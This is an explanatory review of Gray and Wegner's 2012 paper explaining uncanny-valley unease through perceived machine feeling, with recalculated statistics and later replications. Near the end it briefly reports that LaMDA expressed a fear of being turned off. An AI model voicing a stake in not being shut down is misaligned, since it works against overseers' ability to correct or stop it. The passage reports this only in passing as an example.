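# Gray and Wegner's "Feeling Robots and Human Zombies": Mind Perception and the Uncanny Valley

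## The puzzle of eerie robots and the explanation Gray and Wegner proposed

*Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012) is a six-page article in the journal *Cognition* by the psychologists Kurt Gray of the University of North Carolina and Daniel Wegner of Harvard. It concerns the unease that many people feel around robots that look nearly human. Gray and Wegner argued that these robots are unnerving because their humanlike look leads people to see in them a capacity to feel, which people do not expect a machine to have. They also argued that a person who seems unable to feel is unnerving, because people expect other people to feel. The article reports three small experiments alongside the argument.

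### Mori's valley and the explanations on offer in 2012

The puzzle dates from 1970, when Masahiro Mori, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed that people like a robot more as it comes to look more human, but that their liking drops sharply when the likeness is close but imperfect and recovers only as the likeness becomes complete. On a graph of liking against human likeness, the drop forms a dip, which Mori named *bukimi no tani*. According to Kageki's *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), the English phrase "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Mori presented the curve as something he had noticed, and compared the robot designer to a hiker who crosses valleys on the way up a mountain, so that getting nearer the summit does not always mean gaining height.

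By 2012 researchers had run only a few studies of the uncanny valley, with mixed results, and those who did find it disagreed about the cause. MacDorman and Ishiguro had suggested that very humanlike robots remind people of death. Seyama and Nagayama pointed to abnormal facial features. Ramey thought androids were unsettling because they fall between "human" and "machine" and observers cannot easily categorize them. Others proposed threat avoidance, in which people react to small defects in a near-human body as signs of disease or other danger.

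These accounts mostly explain the eeriness by the robot's appearance alone. Gray and Wegner also treated appearance as the trigger, but they proposed that it unsettles people by leading them to infer a mind. They accepted that facial features, categories and threat probably contribute too. They cited a 2009 experiment in which monkeys seemed to show the same aversion, which suggested to them that mind perception does not explain every case.

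### Agency and experience

Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean judging that some being has mental capacities, whether or not it really has them. Gray and Wegner took their account of it from an earlier online study, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which respondents compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included adults, a baby, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a chimpanzee, a dog, a frog, God and a robot. In each survey, respondents answered a single question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

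They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups capacities on which the characters ranked similarly into a few underlying dimensions. It produced two dimensions. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought, and accounted for 8%. Adult humans scored high on both, while God scored high on agency and low on experience.

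The robot was Kismet. The survey's description mentioned its facial expressions and vocal babbling, but respondents still gave it almost no capacity to feel. According to Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, respondents rated Kismet between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child in agency, and about level with the dead woman in experience.

Psychologists dispute whether two is the right number of dimensions. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate about forty beings and things, from rocks to adults, and found that a single scale from no mind to full mind fitted the answers best. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, found three dimensions: body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (guilt, pride, love) and mind (seeing,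 remembering, pursuing a goal). Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three, though not quite the same ones, which split into five under some conditions.

A single dimension would be awkward for Gray and Wegner, whose argument depends on feeling and planning having different effects. But Tzelios and colleagues used only eleven capacities across their four studies, and the surveys below show that people do rate machines differently on the two kinds of capacity. Weisman and colleagues raise a subtler objection. They reproduced the 2007 result using the 2007 method, and concluded that agency and experience describe how people compare different beings, whereas body, heart and mind describe how people divide up mental life itself. Since Gray and Wegner were comparing machines with people, the older pair of dimensions seems suitable. But the three-part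 scheme does show how much "experience" covers. In 2012 Gray and Wegner measured it with two questions, on pain and on fear, and both belong to the body group. A machine that could feel guilt or love might disturb people more, or less, and those two questions would not detect the difference.

### From a humanlike face to unease

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A humanlike appearance suggests a capacity for experience.
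2. People hold that machines essentially lack experience.
3. When something violates a deep-rooted expectation, people feel uneasy.
4. So humanlike robots make people uneasy.

Gray and Wegner illustrated the link between looks and experience with humanlike eyes, which convey emotion. They relied on earlier social psychology research for the link between unease and violated expectations, which psychologists call expectancy violations. That research had found the effect in a variety of domains.

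The claim about machines needs more defense. Gray and Wegner pointed to the wide gap in experience that people see between humans and robots, and to work by Haslam and colleagues, who had found that people treat experience, more than agency, as an essential quality. People regard an essential quality as fixed, so a change of appearance cannot add or remove it. Someone who merely assumed that robots do not happen to feel might change their mind on meeting one with expressive eyes, but someone who thinks a machine could never feel would have an impression that contradicts their belief. Haslam's research, however, was about how people attribute humanness to themselves and to others. It was Gray and Wegner who extended the idea to machines, and they worded that step as an "if".

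Robots also fall short of adults in agency, but Gray and Wegner gave two reasons why a machine that plans would be less disturbing than one that feels. People already live with machines that do a good deal on their own, and feeling may be more central than planning to people's idea of a human.

The steps about machines and violated expectations are enough to imply that the idea of a feeling machine is unsettling, even if the machine is a grey box. Only the step about looks connects that idea to the uncanny valley. A reader can therefore accept that people dislike the thought of a computer that feels fear and still doubt that this has anything to do with an android's face. A later rival, the dehumanization hypothesis, proposes the reverse, that observers first attribute a mind to the android and then deny that it has one.

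The same reasoning applies in reverse to people. If observers expect every human to have experience, someone who seems to lack it should disturb them by violating that expectation. Gray and Wegner thought this would explain why people who appear incapable of fear or love, such as psychopaths, are unnerving.

They drew three predictions and ran one experiment on each:

- A humanlike robot should unnerve people at least partly because they see more experience in it, and not because they see more agency.
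- A machine that people think can feel, but not plan or control itself, should be unnerving even without a humanlike appearance.
- A person who seems to lack experience, but not agency, should be unnerving too.

Gray and Wegner's theory differs from its competitors in predicting that people will be uneasy about a machine they think can feel, even if it has no human features. An explanation based on odd facial features gives no reason to expect unease about a computer with no face. Confirming the prediction would support the general idea about feeling machines, but it would not show what people react to when a machine does have a face.

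### The human zombie

The "zombies" of the title are philosophical zombies, imagined beings that are physically and behaviourally identical to people but have no conscious experience. Gray and Wegner, citing the philosopher David Chalmers, suggested that their theory also explains why this idea seems so strange.

The man in Gray and Wegner's questionnaire is not strictly a zombie. Participants saw a picture of him and read that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear, or otherwise experience what a normal person can. Nobody could ever discover this about a real zombie, because it would flinch from a hot stove, complain of pain, and have the same brain scan as anyone else. People would presumably work and eat beside zombies without unease. A man who cannot feel pain or fear would probably reveal his condition quite soon, by burning his hand or standing too near a ledge. Participants may have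 pictured somebody damaged or dangerous, which could account for some of their discomfort.

The questionnaire is arguably close enough for Gray and Wegner's purpose, because they wanted to explain why the idea is strange, and a philosopher describing a zombie also has to say that it lacks conscious experience. But the questionnaire tests reactions to a description, whereas Mori was writing about reactions to things people see.

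Lacking experience, in the psychologists' sense, is also not quite the same as lacking consciousness. In the 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues described consciousness to respondents as "having experiences and being aware of things". It belonged about equally to both dimensions, with a loading (a measure of how closely a capacity tracks a dimension) of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Hunger scored 0.97 and 0.15. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, a study in which people filled in a similar questionnaire after playing a game, consciousness fell narrowly on the agency side. So ordinary people seem to connect being conscious with thinking and planning nearly as much as with feeling. A zombie has no consciousness of any kind, whereas the description of the man in the questionnaire dwells on sensation and emotion.

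### Do people expect machines to lack feeling?

A small side study in the 2012 article fits the premise poorly. Gray and Wegner asked 28 people online how well words for agency and words for experience describe typical computers and typical humans. Participants rated the agency words higher for both, by about the same margin. If people thought of computers as lacking feeling in particular, the margin should have been wider for computers. One could object that this result deserves little weight, because the study had so few participants and they rated computers so near the bottom of the scale that a wider margin had little room to appear.

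The answer is clearer in larger surveys. Ladak and colleagues had 975 US adults rate the agency and experience of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities from 0 to 100. Average agency for the AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Experience, which the researchers measured by asking about pain and pleasure, ranged from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie. Adult humans scored 97 and a dinner plate scored 4. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from a rock, and even Jennie scored far below an ant.

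The ranking also modestly supports the step about looks. After Jennie, the highest scores for experience went to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Replika, a companion chatbot with a virtual human body. But all three are also built for company or conversation, so their looks may not explain their scores.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, found a similar pattern for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In November 2024 they asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to rate 40 capacities on a seven-point scale. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones 1.12, where 1 is the lowest possible answer. People who had just watched a five-minute video presenting the models as companions gave higher emotional ratings than others, 2.15 against 1.62,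 so the expectation can shift a little, though it did not shift for bodily capacities. Emotional ratings had hardly moved when the team repeated part of the survey in August 2025, but the "emotional" items they repeated were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, which give little evidence about whether people's views on machine pain or fear had changed.

Average ratings of AI consciousness can be low even when many people are open to the possibility. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, which found that most of the Americans surveyed would grant language models at least some possibility of consciousness. In another survey, about a fifth of US adults thought that sentient AI already existed.

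The word "essentially" is harder to defend. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024, defining subjective experience for them as including perception and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median respondent put the chance that some AI system already had it at 5%, rising to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI would never have it was 25%, but people who believed that machines lack feeling by nature should have answered close to 100%.

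Gray and Wegner could answer that a forecast is a considered opinion, while unease comes from something less considered. They did hold that the two can differ. In their follow-up study, people explicitly rated agency as more characteristic of the human mind than experience, yet linked the human mind more strongly with experience in a test of quick associations. But that test was about human minds, and the belief at issue is about machines.

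These surveys suggest that most people expect today's machines not to feel but do not rule out that later ones will. A robot that seems to feel still violates that expectation, but the expectation can weaken over time. Gray and Wegner explained people's calm about machines that plan partly by familiarity, and they left open whether the uncanny valley changes as people spend more time with sociable robots. Their argument implies that the unease would fade if feeling machines came to seem ordinary.

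## The three experiments of 2012 and what their numbers show

Gray and Wegner used the same ratings in all three experiments. Participants rated how "uneasy," "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and Gray and Wegner averaged the three answers to measure unease. Participants used the same scale to answer two questions about experience (pain and fear) and two about agency (planning and self-control).

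The article gives means, standard deviations and significance tests, but not the effect size d, which is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of the scores. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls effect sizes the most important outcome of empirical studies, partly because they let researchers compare results across studies. The values of d below are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

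### Kaspar from the front and from behind

The first experiment had 120 participants, recruited in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each person watched one of two 12-second videos of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire that researchers have used to help children with autism. One video clearly showed Kaspar's humanlike face, and the other showed the robot from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. The reported statistics imply that the analysis covered 113 people, and the article does not account for the other seven.

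People who saw the robot's face reported more unease (1.77 against 1.32, d about 0.65). They also attributed more experience to the robot (1.71 against 1.30, d about 0.52), but no more agency (1.87 against 2.00). Gray and Wegner had predicted this pattern. The unease was mild, though, since even the group that saw the face averaged less than 2 on a scale that starts at 1.

The experimenters knew which video each person was watching and could have influenced the answers without meaning to. Gray and Wegner removed this problem in the other two experiments, where the experimenters did not know which version a participant had.

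The experiment also cannot show a valley. Mori's curve rises, falls and rises again, and two views of one robot give only two points. People found a face creepier than a bundle of wires, but they would also do so if unease increased steadily with human likeness.

Brink, Gray and Wellman concede this limit in *Creepiness Creeps In*, a later study in which they showed the same two views of Kaspar to 240 children aged 3 to 18. They scored how creepy and weird each child found Kaspar, then subtracted the child's score for Nao, a friendlier-looking robot. Children found the front view creepier than the back view only from about age nine, and the gap widened with age. The basic difference therefore appeared again in a larger sample, at least among older children.

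In Brink and colleagues' study, the youngest children who saw more mind in the robot found it less creepy. From age ten there was no significant relation, but the study had few older teenagers and so little chance of detecting one. It also combined agency and experience into a single score, so it does not test the role of experience alone.

### The mediation test

Gray and Wegner wanted to know whether perceived experience accounts for the effect of Kaspar's face. They used a Sobel test, which combines two links: a, from the robot's appearance to perceived experience, and b, from perceived experience to unease. If s<sub>a</sub> and s<sub>b</sub> are the standard errors (the uncertainty in each estimate), the test statistic is

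Z = ab / √(b²s<sub>a</sub>² + a²s<sub>b</sub>²)

A t value is an estimate divided by its standard error. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by s<sub>a</sub>s<sub>b</sub> therefore leaves nothing but the two t values. The article reports 2.69 for the first link and 4.30 for the second, so

Z = 2.69 × 4.30 / √(2.69² + 4.30²) = 11.57 / 5.07 = 2.28

This is the figure in the article, and it passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

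The exact match suggests that Gray and Wegner used the wrong t value for the second link. According to guidance from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, England, the regression for that link should also include the independent variable, here the view of the robot. The 4.30 comes from a regression that included perceived agency instead.

Correcting this probably changes little. The published figures imply correlations of about 0.25 between view and perceived experience, 0.31 between view and unease, and 0.40 between perceived experience and unease. With these correlations, the missing t value is an estimated 3.9, which gives a Z of about 2.2. By the same estimates, perceived experience mediates a little over a quarter of the effect, or roughly 0.12 of the 0.45 points. Gray and Wegner claimed only that perceived experience "at least partially" mediates the unease, and on these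 numbers most of the effect of the face would have some other source.

Even that quarter depends on the assumption that seeing experience in the robot causes the unease, and the test cannot check this. Gray and Wegner assigned the videos at random, so the face caused the differences in both ratings, but they did not randomly assign how much experience viewers perceived. Someone who finds Kaspar creepy for another reason, such as its stiff features, might therefore conclude that it can feel. Or some viewers may find the robot more lifelike than others do and so give higher ratings on both scales.

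If the test is run in reverse, with unease as the step between the face and perceived experience, the t values are 3.40 and 4.30 and Z is 2.67, which is higher than before. A significant Z is therefore no evidence for the order that Gray and Wegner preferred, though this result doesn't show that the reverse order is true.

Sample size is also a concern. Preacher and Leonardelli warn in *Calculation for the Sobel Test* that the test works well only in large samples, and they recommend bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data) when the raw ratings are available. Gray and Wegner acknowledged that the experiment was correlational and gave this as their reason for running the next one.

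### A computer that feels hunger and fear

In the second experiment, Gray and Wegner directly varied whether a computer was described as able to feel. They gave 45 people, with an average age of 19, a questionnaire about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer." One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. Another read that it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. A third read that it could act independently, control itself and plan ahead.

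Unease averaged 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that plans and 3.27 for the one that feels. The difference between the first two was not significant. This experiment gives much better evidence than the mediation test, because random assignment means that the descriptions caused the greater unease about the computer that feels. The effect also occurred without a face, as the theory predicts.

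The d for the feeling computer against the ordinary one is about 4.4. If both sets of answers followed a bell curve, the two groups would overlap by only about 3%. The d is this large partly because nearly everyone who read about the ordinary computer answered close to 1, the bottom of the scale. Their answers had a standard deviation of only 0.24, and d is the difference between the means divided by the spread. Still, a gap of two points on a five-point scale is large, and its cause is more in doubt than its size.

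Gray and Wegner chose hunger and fear as their examples of feeling, both unpleasant states that could make a machine dangerous. A powerful computer that is hungry presumably wants something, and a frightened one might defend itself. Describing a computer that could feel only contentment would have separated the capacity to feel from the threat. The planning computer, by contrast, was described as having self-control, which is reassuring.

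The feeling description also had a stronger effect than the planning description, raising perceived experience by 3.50 points while the planning description raised perceived agency by 2.14. This difference in strength can't explain the result, because unease rose by about 0.59 for each added point of experience and by about 0.07 for each added point of agency. Experience therefore had roughly nine times the effect per point.

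A harder problem is that the feeling computer was also more surprising than the planning one. Gray and Wegner themselves said that people are used to machines with a good deal of agency. Their theory attributes the unease to a violated expectation, but they never asked participants what they had expected or how surprised they were, and they included no computer with a bizarre property unrelated to feeling. The experiment therefore can't distinguish unease about machine feeling from unease about any sufficiently strange claim. It also didn't include a computer that both feels and plans, which is probably how most people imagine a humanlike machine.

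### A man who cannot feel

The third experiment used the same design with 44 people, again with an average age of 19. Each person saw a picture of a man and read that he was "quite normal," unable to plan or make goals (without agency), or unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear (without experience). Average unease was 1.88 for the normal man, 1.98 for the man without agency and 2.88 for the man without experience. The effect size (d) for the difference between the man without experience and the normal man is about 1.1.

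Describing the man as unable to plan lowered his perceived agency by 1.84 points, and describing him as unable to feel lowered his perceived experience by 1.98. These drops were nearly equal, so a weaker description does not explain the calm reaction to the man who could not plan.

The article contains an error in this experiment's effect size. Eta squared is the share of the variation in the ratings that the difference between conditions accounts for, and it follows directly from the F statistic, which tests whether the group means differ. For F(2,41) = 6.50, the calculation is

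η² = (2 × 6.50) / (2 × 6.50 + 41) = 13 / 54 = 0.24

The article gives eta squared as 0.49, which is the square root of 0.24. The published means and standard deviations also yield 0.24, and the other eta squared values in the article agree with their F statistics, so the article appears to have reported eta instead of eta squared here. The description of the man accounted for about a quarter of the variation in unease, not about half. This does not affect the significance test.

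Participants also gave the normal man a strangely low rating for the capacity to feel pain and fear, an average of 3.68 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.73. For the answers to vary that much, some people must have scored him below 2. It is hard to believe they thought a normal man could barely feel pain, so perhaps they misread the question or took it to be about how easily he is hurt or frightened. With about 15 people in each group, a few such answers can noticeably lower the average.

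### Comparing the three experiments

The average ratings from all three experiments are as follows.

| What participants saw or read about | Experience | Agency | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| Kaspar from the front | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.77 |
| Ordinary computer | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Feeling computer | 4.53 | 1.83 | 3.27 |
| Planning computer | 1.03 | 3.97 | 1.36 |
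| Normal man | 3.68 | 4.14 | 1.88 |
| Man without agency | 4.10 | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| Man without experience | 1.70 | 3.50 | 2.88 |

Kaspar, the robot with the humanlike face, was rated no more unsettling than the picture of the normal man. The comparison is loose because different people gave the two ratings in different settings, but it suggests that the only robot participants saw was not very eerie. The strong reactions were to written descriptions. The experiments therefore give much stronger support to the claim that the idea of a feeling machine is unsettling than to the claim that this idea explains why some faces are eerie.

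A rough calculation also suggests that perceived experience leaves a large part of the reaction to Kaspar's face unexplained. Seeing the face raised perceived experience by 0.41 points. If each point adds 0.59 to unease, as in the computer experiment, this would account for about 0.24 of the 0.45 increase in unease, or around half. The mediation figures gave about a quarter. The calculation assumes that unease rises in a straight line with perceived experience, and at the same rate for a robot on video as for a computer described on paper. Neither is certain.

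The small groups also make the effect sizes imprecise. Assuming equal group sizes, the approximate 95% confidence intervals for d are 0.3 to 1.0 for Kaspar's face, 3.1 to 5.7 for the feeling computer and 0.4 to 1.9 for the unfeeling man. The direction of each result is fairly secure, but later studies with larger samples give better estimates of the size.

### The side study and the association test

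In a side study to the computer experiment, Gray and Wegner had 28 people rate how well agency words and experience words describe computers and humans. On the 11-point scale, humans averaged 7.20 and computers 1.26. Agency words averaged 4.74 and experience words 3.72. The gap between humans and computers was not significantly larger for experience words than for agency words (F = 0.02, p = 0.89).

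Gray and Wegner took this to mean that the unease in the computer experiment was not due to experience words applying especially to humans. But the same result counts against their premise about machines.

"Feeling Robots and Human Zombies" is weak evidence on whether people see computers as lacking experience more than agency. Computers averaged about 1.8 for agency and 0.75 for experience, on a scale that apparently started at 0. The results were slightly different in the main experiments, where the normal man scored higher than the ordinary computer by 2.65 points on experience and 2.31 on agency. Groups of this size can't reliably detect such a small difference between the two gaps, and the much larger survey by Ladak and colleagues is a better guide.

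Gray and Wegner replied that what people say about minds when asked directly differs from what they feel. On this view, people's unease about the man who cannot feel reveals a deeper expectation centered on experience.

In support, Gray and Wegner cited a follow-up implicit association test in which people linked the human mind more strongly with experience than with agency. In this kind of test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and faster sorting when two categories share a key indicates a stronger mental link between them. The article gives no sample size, effect size or significance test for the result and cites it only as raw data from 2010, so readers cannot check it.

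Without that follow-up, the reply is close to circular, because Gray and Wegner attribute the unease to a deep expectation about experience, and their main published evidence for that expectation is the unease itself.

### The limits that Gray and Wegner conceded

Gray and Wegner noted that their materials were narrow and called for replications with a variety of humanlike robots. They asked whether there is a tipping point at which a face becomes uncanny, and whether people who have difficulty perceiving minds, such as some people with autism, are less susceptible. They also acknowledged research in which people treat machines as if they have some experience, but thought it was compatible with their view because someone who calls a car upset does not really believe it.

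Gray and Wegner's most serious concession was about monkeys, which presumably have no theory of what machines can feel. They cited a 2009 study by Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar in which five long-tailed macaques looked less often at a fairly realistic artificial monkey face than at either a crude artificial face or a photograph of a real one.

Later evidence is mixed. Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022), in *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley*, point out that the crude face in the 2009 study was gray with red pupils, so it may have drawn attention because it was novel. They showed eleven rhesus monkeys faces at five levels of realism, all with hair and natural coloring. Realism had no significant overall effect on how often or how long the monkeys looked. The only hints of a valley came from a few finer measures, such as looks at the eyes of neutral faces.

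In *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception*, Martini, Bognár and colleagues (2026) did find a dip in how often monkeys looked at animated bodies. Eight rhesus monkeys watched animated monkey bodies and looked least often at a gray version without fur, color or texture. But this version was the second least realistic of the five, whereas Mori's valley lies close to full likeness. The most realistic animation drew about as many looks as real video.

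All of these studies measured where monkeys look, and a monkey may look away from a picture because it is bored. The case that mind perception does not fully explain the uncanny valley is therefore weaker than Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012.

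## Tests in which a machine is described as feeling or says that it feels

Gray and Wegner's largest effect, unease about a computer that could feel hunger and fear, came from a questionnaire completed by 45 people. Other researchers have since tested the effect with robots, smart speakers and virtual characters, mostly using vignettes, short written descriptions that people read instead of meeting the machine. The effect has replicated well, though it is smaller than it looked in 2012. It is less clear how much of the unease comes from the idea that a machine can feel, and how much from the idea that it has a mind at all.

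### Feeling compared with planning

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, ran four online experiments with vignettes about a new generation of robots. Each reader's vignette described the robot as simply a tool, as an "agent" that could plan ahead and control itself, or as an "experiencer" that could feel. Readers found the experiencer eeriest, followed by the agent and then the tool.

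The first part of that ranking agrees with the 2012 result, but the second part is new. Gray and Wegner had found no significant difference between a computer that plans and an ordinary one. With about 15 people per group, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The studies also used different machines, and a humanoid robot with its own plans is probably less familiar than a computer that runs on its own. So planning seems able to unsettle people too, but less than feeling does.

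The differences between the robots shrank when Appel and colleagues said that the robot would work in nursing. This does not fit easily with Gray and Wegner's explanation, because a nursing robot is still a machine and its feelings should still violate the expectation that machines do not feel. Perhaps people expect care work to involve feeling. Or perhaps a definite job reassures readers about what the robot will do, in which case some of the unease in the other experiments was worry about the machine's intentions. Giving the robot a gender did not change the pattern.

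Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested a case that Gray and Wegner had left out, a machine that can both feel (experience) and plan (agency). They asked 115 adults to rate a hypothetical smart speaker with experience, agency, both or neither. The adults rated the speaker with experience alone uncannier than the speaker with neither and the one with agency alone. They also rated the speaker with both uncannier than the one with neither. It scored higher than the speaker with agency alone too, but that difference fell just short of significance. Adding agency to experience did not appear to make the speaker uncannier.

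*Does the Uncanny Valley Effect Exist When Voice Assistants Have Minds* (2026) varied the experience, agency and appearance of voice assistants separately. Experience affected eeriness, but agency had no effect on average. Humanlike looks also made the assistants eerier, though more attractive. With only 34 participants, the experiment is weak evidence that agency has no effect, but its result for experience fits the other studies.

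### One scene with four explanations

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) varied a character's apparent mind while people watched it. They showed 92 people a virtual-reality scene in which two digital characters had an emotional conversation. According to the news site ZME Science, the characters, a man and a woman, talked about the heat; she complained about her lack of free time and a friend who was late, and he sympathized.

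Stein and Ohler showed every participant the same recording and changed only what they said about it. Half the participants believed that people controlled the characters, and half believed that computers did. Within each half, some thought the conversation was scripted and others thought the characters were acting on their own. Participants felt significantly more eeriness when they believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences.

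All four groups in Stein and Ohler's study watched the same recording, so the characters' looks cannot explain the difference between the groups. A stiff mouth, for example, would have bothered all of them equally. The two views of Kaspar could not rule out looks in this way. The groups also did not differ significantly in how humanlike or attractive they found the characters, although with about 23 people in each, the study could have missed a small difference.

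Stein and Ohler called the result an "uncanny valley of mind", meaning unease caused by a machine's apparent mental abilities rather than its looks. The name overstates the result, because comparing four explanations of one scene does not show a valley-shaped curve. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, say that researchers typically use the term only for the initial drop in liking, because arguably no existing machine has enough of a mind to test whether liking recovers.

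It is also unclear whether agency or experience disturbed people. The computer characters expressed the same frustration and sympathy whether or not they had a script. A viewer could credit scripted feelings to a human writer, but without a script the computer had to come up with the sympathy itself. That suggests at least agency, but it suggests experience only if the viewer concluded that the computer meant what it said.

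Stein and Ohler found that human-controlled characters seemed eerier when their empathy was scripted than when it was spontaneous. This resembles the 2012 result about the man who cannot feel, because someone reciting sympathy may lack the feeling that observers expect. But people may dislike recited sympathy because it is insincere.

Unlike Gray and Wegner, Stein and Ohler suggested that the unease comes from a threat to human distinctiveness. Stein and MacDorman (2024) explain in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that many people think emotion, empathy, creativity and higher thought make humans special, so a machine that seems to have them threatens that status. This would explain why a planning robot is eerier than a tool. The two explanations also lead to different forecasts, because unease at a violated expectation should fade as feeling machines become common, while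 unease at a threat to human distinctiveness might grow.

### Larger samples and differences between people

Grundke and colleagues provide the best estimates of the effect's size. They ran two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first had 391 participants, mostly young Germans, and the second had 617 US adults from a panel balanced by age, sex and ethnicity.

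Grundke and colleagues had participants read about a robot called Ellix. In one version it followed instructions and could neither learn nor make complex decisions. In the other it had self-control, morality and memory, could plan ahead, and was getting software to make it "truly sentient" to hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Participants rated its eeriness on a seven-point scale, using the same three words as Gray and Wegner. The robot with a mind had an average rating of 3.38, compared with 1.91 for the robot without one, in the first experiment (d = 0.98), and 3.78 compared with 2.40 in the second (d = 0.74).

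These effects are far smaller than the d of about 4.4 for the feeling computer in 2012, but the narrow spread of answers inflated the 2012 figure. As a share of the whole scale, the gap was about 51% in 2012 and about 24% in both later experiments. From Appel and colleagues' data, Grundke and colleagues calculated a d of 1.08 between a feeling robot and a tool, so an effect near 1 seems realistic for vignettes. That is large by psychology's standards, though the average rating of Ellix with a mind was still below the middle of the scale.

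Neither experiment can show that feeling was the cause. Ellix had both agency and experience in one version and neither in the other. The check on whether readers had noticed also combined the two into one score. The mindless Ellix was also obedient and useful, which is reassuring in itself. Evidence that feeling matters more than planning must come from designs that separate them, such as those of Appel and Taylor.

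Grundke and colleagues also examined who reacts most strongly. They measured participants' attitudes to robots and their affinity for technology (roughly, how much they enjoy exploring technical systems) before anyone read about Ellix. The following figures show how many points eerier Ellix seemed with a mind than without one, for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each trait.

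| Participants | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| More negative about robots | 1.96 | 1.63 |
| Less negative about robots | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Low affinity for technology | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| High affinity for technology | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Dislike of robots adds to the effect but does not fully explain it, because even people who enjoy technology found the robot with a mind about a point eerier.

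Grundke and colleagues expected people with strong monotheistic beliefs to react more to a robot with a mind, because they may see humans as above the rest of creation. Neither experiment found this, which is slight evidence against the idea that such robots unsettle people by threatening human distinctiveness. But both samples had few strong believers, and average religiosity was 2.03 and 2.87 out of 7.

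The other trait was the tendency to see human qualities in things like cars. A feeling machine should surprise such people less, so Gray and Wegner's theory implies that they should react less strongly. They did in both experiments, by 0.26 and 0.28 points for each standard deviation of the trait, but neither result was quite significant (p = 0.080 and 0.056). Combining the two p values gives about 0.01, but this calculation was unplanned, so it is only a hint that violated expectations explain the reaction.

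### A counselor that talks about its own feelings

In a vignette, the researcher states that the machine can feel. Chatbots can now make the claim themselves, and users can decide whether to believe it. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) gives the example of LaMDA, a Google system that expressed a fear of being turned off and became famous in 2022 when an engineer claimed it was sentient.

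Jang and colleagues had 193 Korean university students chat with "Cure", an AI counselor, about academic stress, relationships and time management. The conversation followed a script, and students chose from prewritten replies. Some saw a faceless robotic device as Cure's picture, and others saw a stock photograph of a woman. Cure also revealed different amounts about itself:

- With no self-disclosure, it said that high expectations hold many people back.
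- With low self-disclosure, it said that students it had counseled felt overwhelmed and frustrated by high expectations.
- With high self-disclosure, it said that it had felt this way itself.

Students then rated how close they felt to Cure (intimacy) and how competent they thought it was as a counselor (trust), on seven-point scales. The averages below are adjusted for students' prior beliefs about the minds of AI counselors.

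| Appearance | Self-disclosure | Intimacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | None | 3.25 | 4.12 |
| Machine-like | Low | 4.21 | 4.37 |
| Machine-like | High | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Humanlike | None | 2.90 | 3.19 |
| Humanlike | Low | 3.35 | 3.83 |
| Humanlike | High | 4.11 | 4.26 |

With the machine-like picture, intimacy rose at low disclosure and then fell almost to where it had started. Trust followed a similar pattern, but it did not differ significantly between any two levels of disclosure. With the photograph, intimacy and trust were highest when Cure talked about its own feelings.

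Jang and colleagues explain the fall in Gray and Wegner's terms. They argue that a machine that claims deep feelings contradicts the belief that machines do not feel, while an agent that looks human does not.

The humanlike version of Cure that confided its own frustration came second out of six on both intimacy and trust. Under Gray and Wegner's theory, however, it should have been the most unsettling of the six, because the students knew that Cure was an AI in every version and a human face should only have added to the clash.

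The theory could still hold if the students reacted to the photograph as though it were a person. The humanlike counselor that revealed nothing did get the lowest scores for intimacy and trust, a little like the man who cannot feel. But if a human face makes people apply their expectations about humans, feelings behind that face should not disturb them, and the theory no longer explains why a humanlike robot is eerie. Gray and Wegner could fairly reply that the photograph showed a real woman, while the uncanny valley concerns faces that are not quite human, but then the experiment did not test the uncanny valley.

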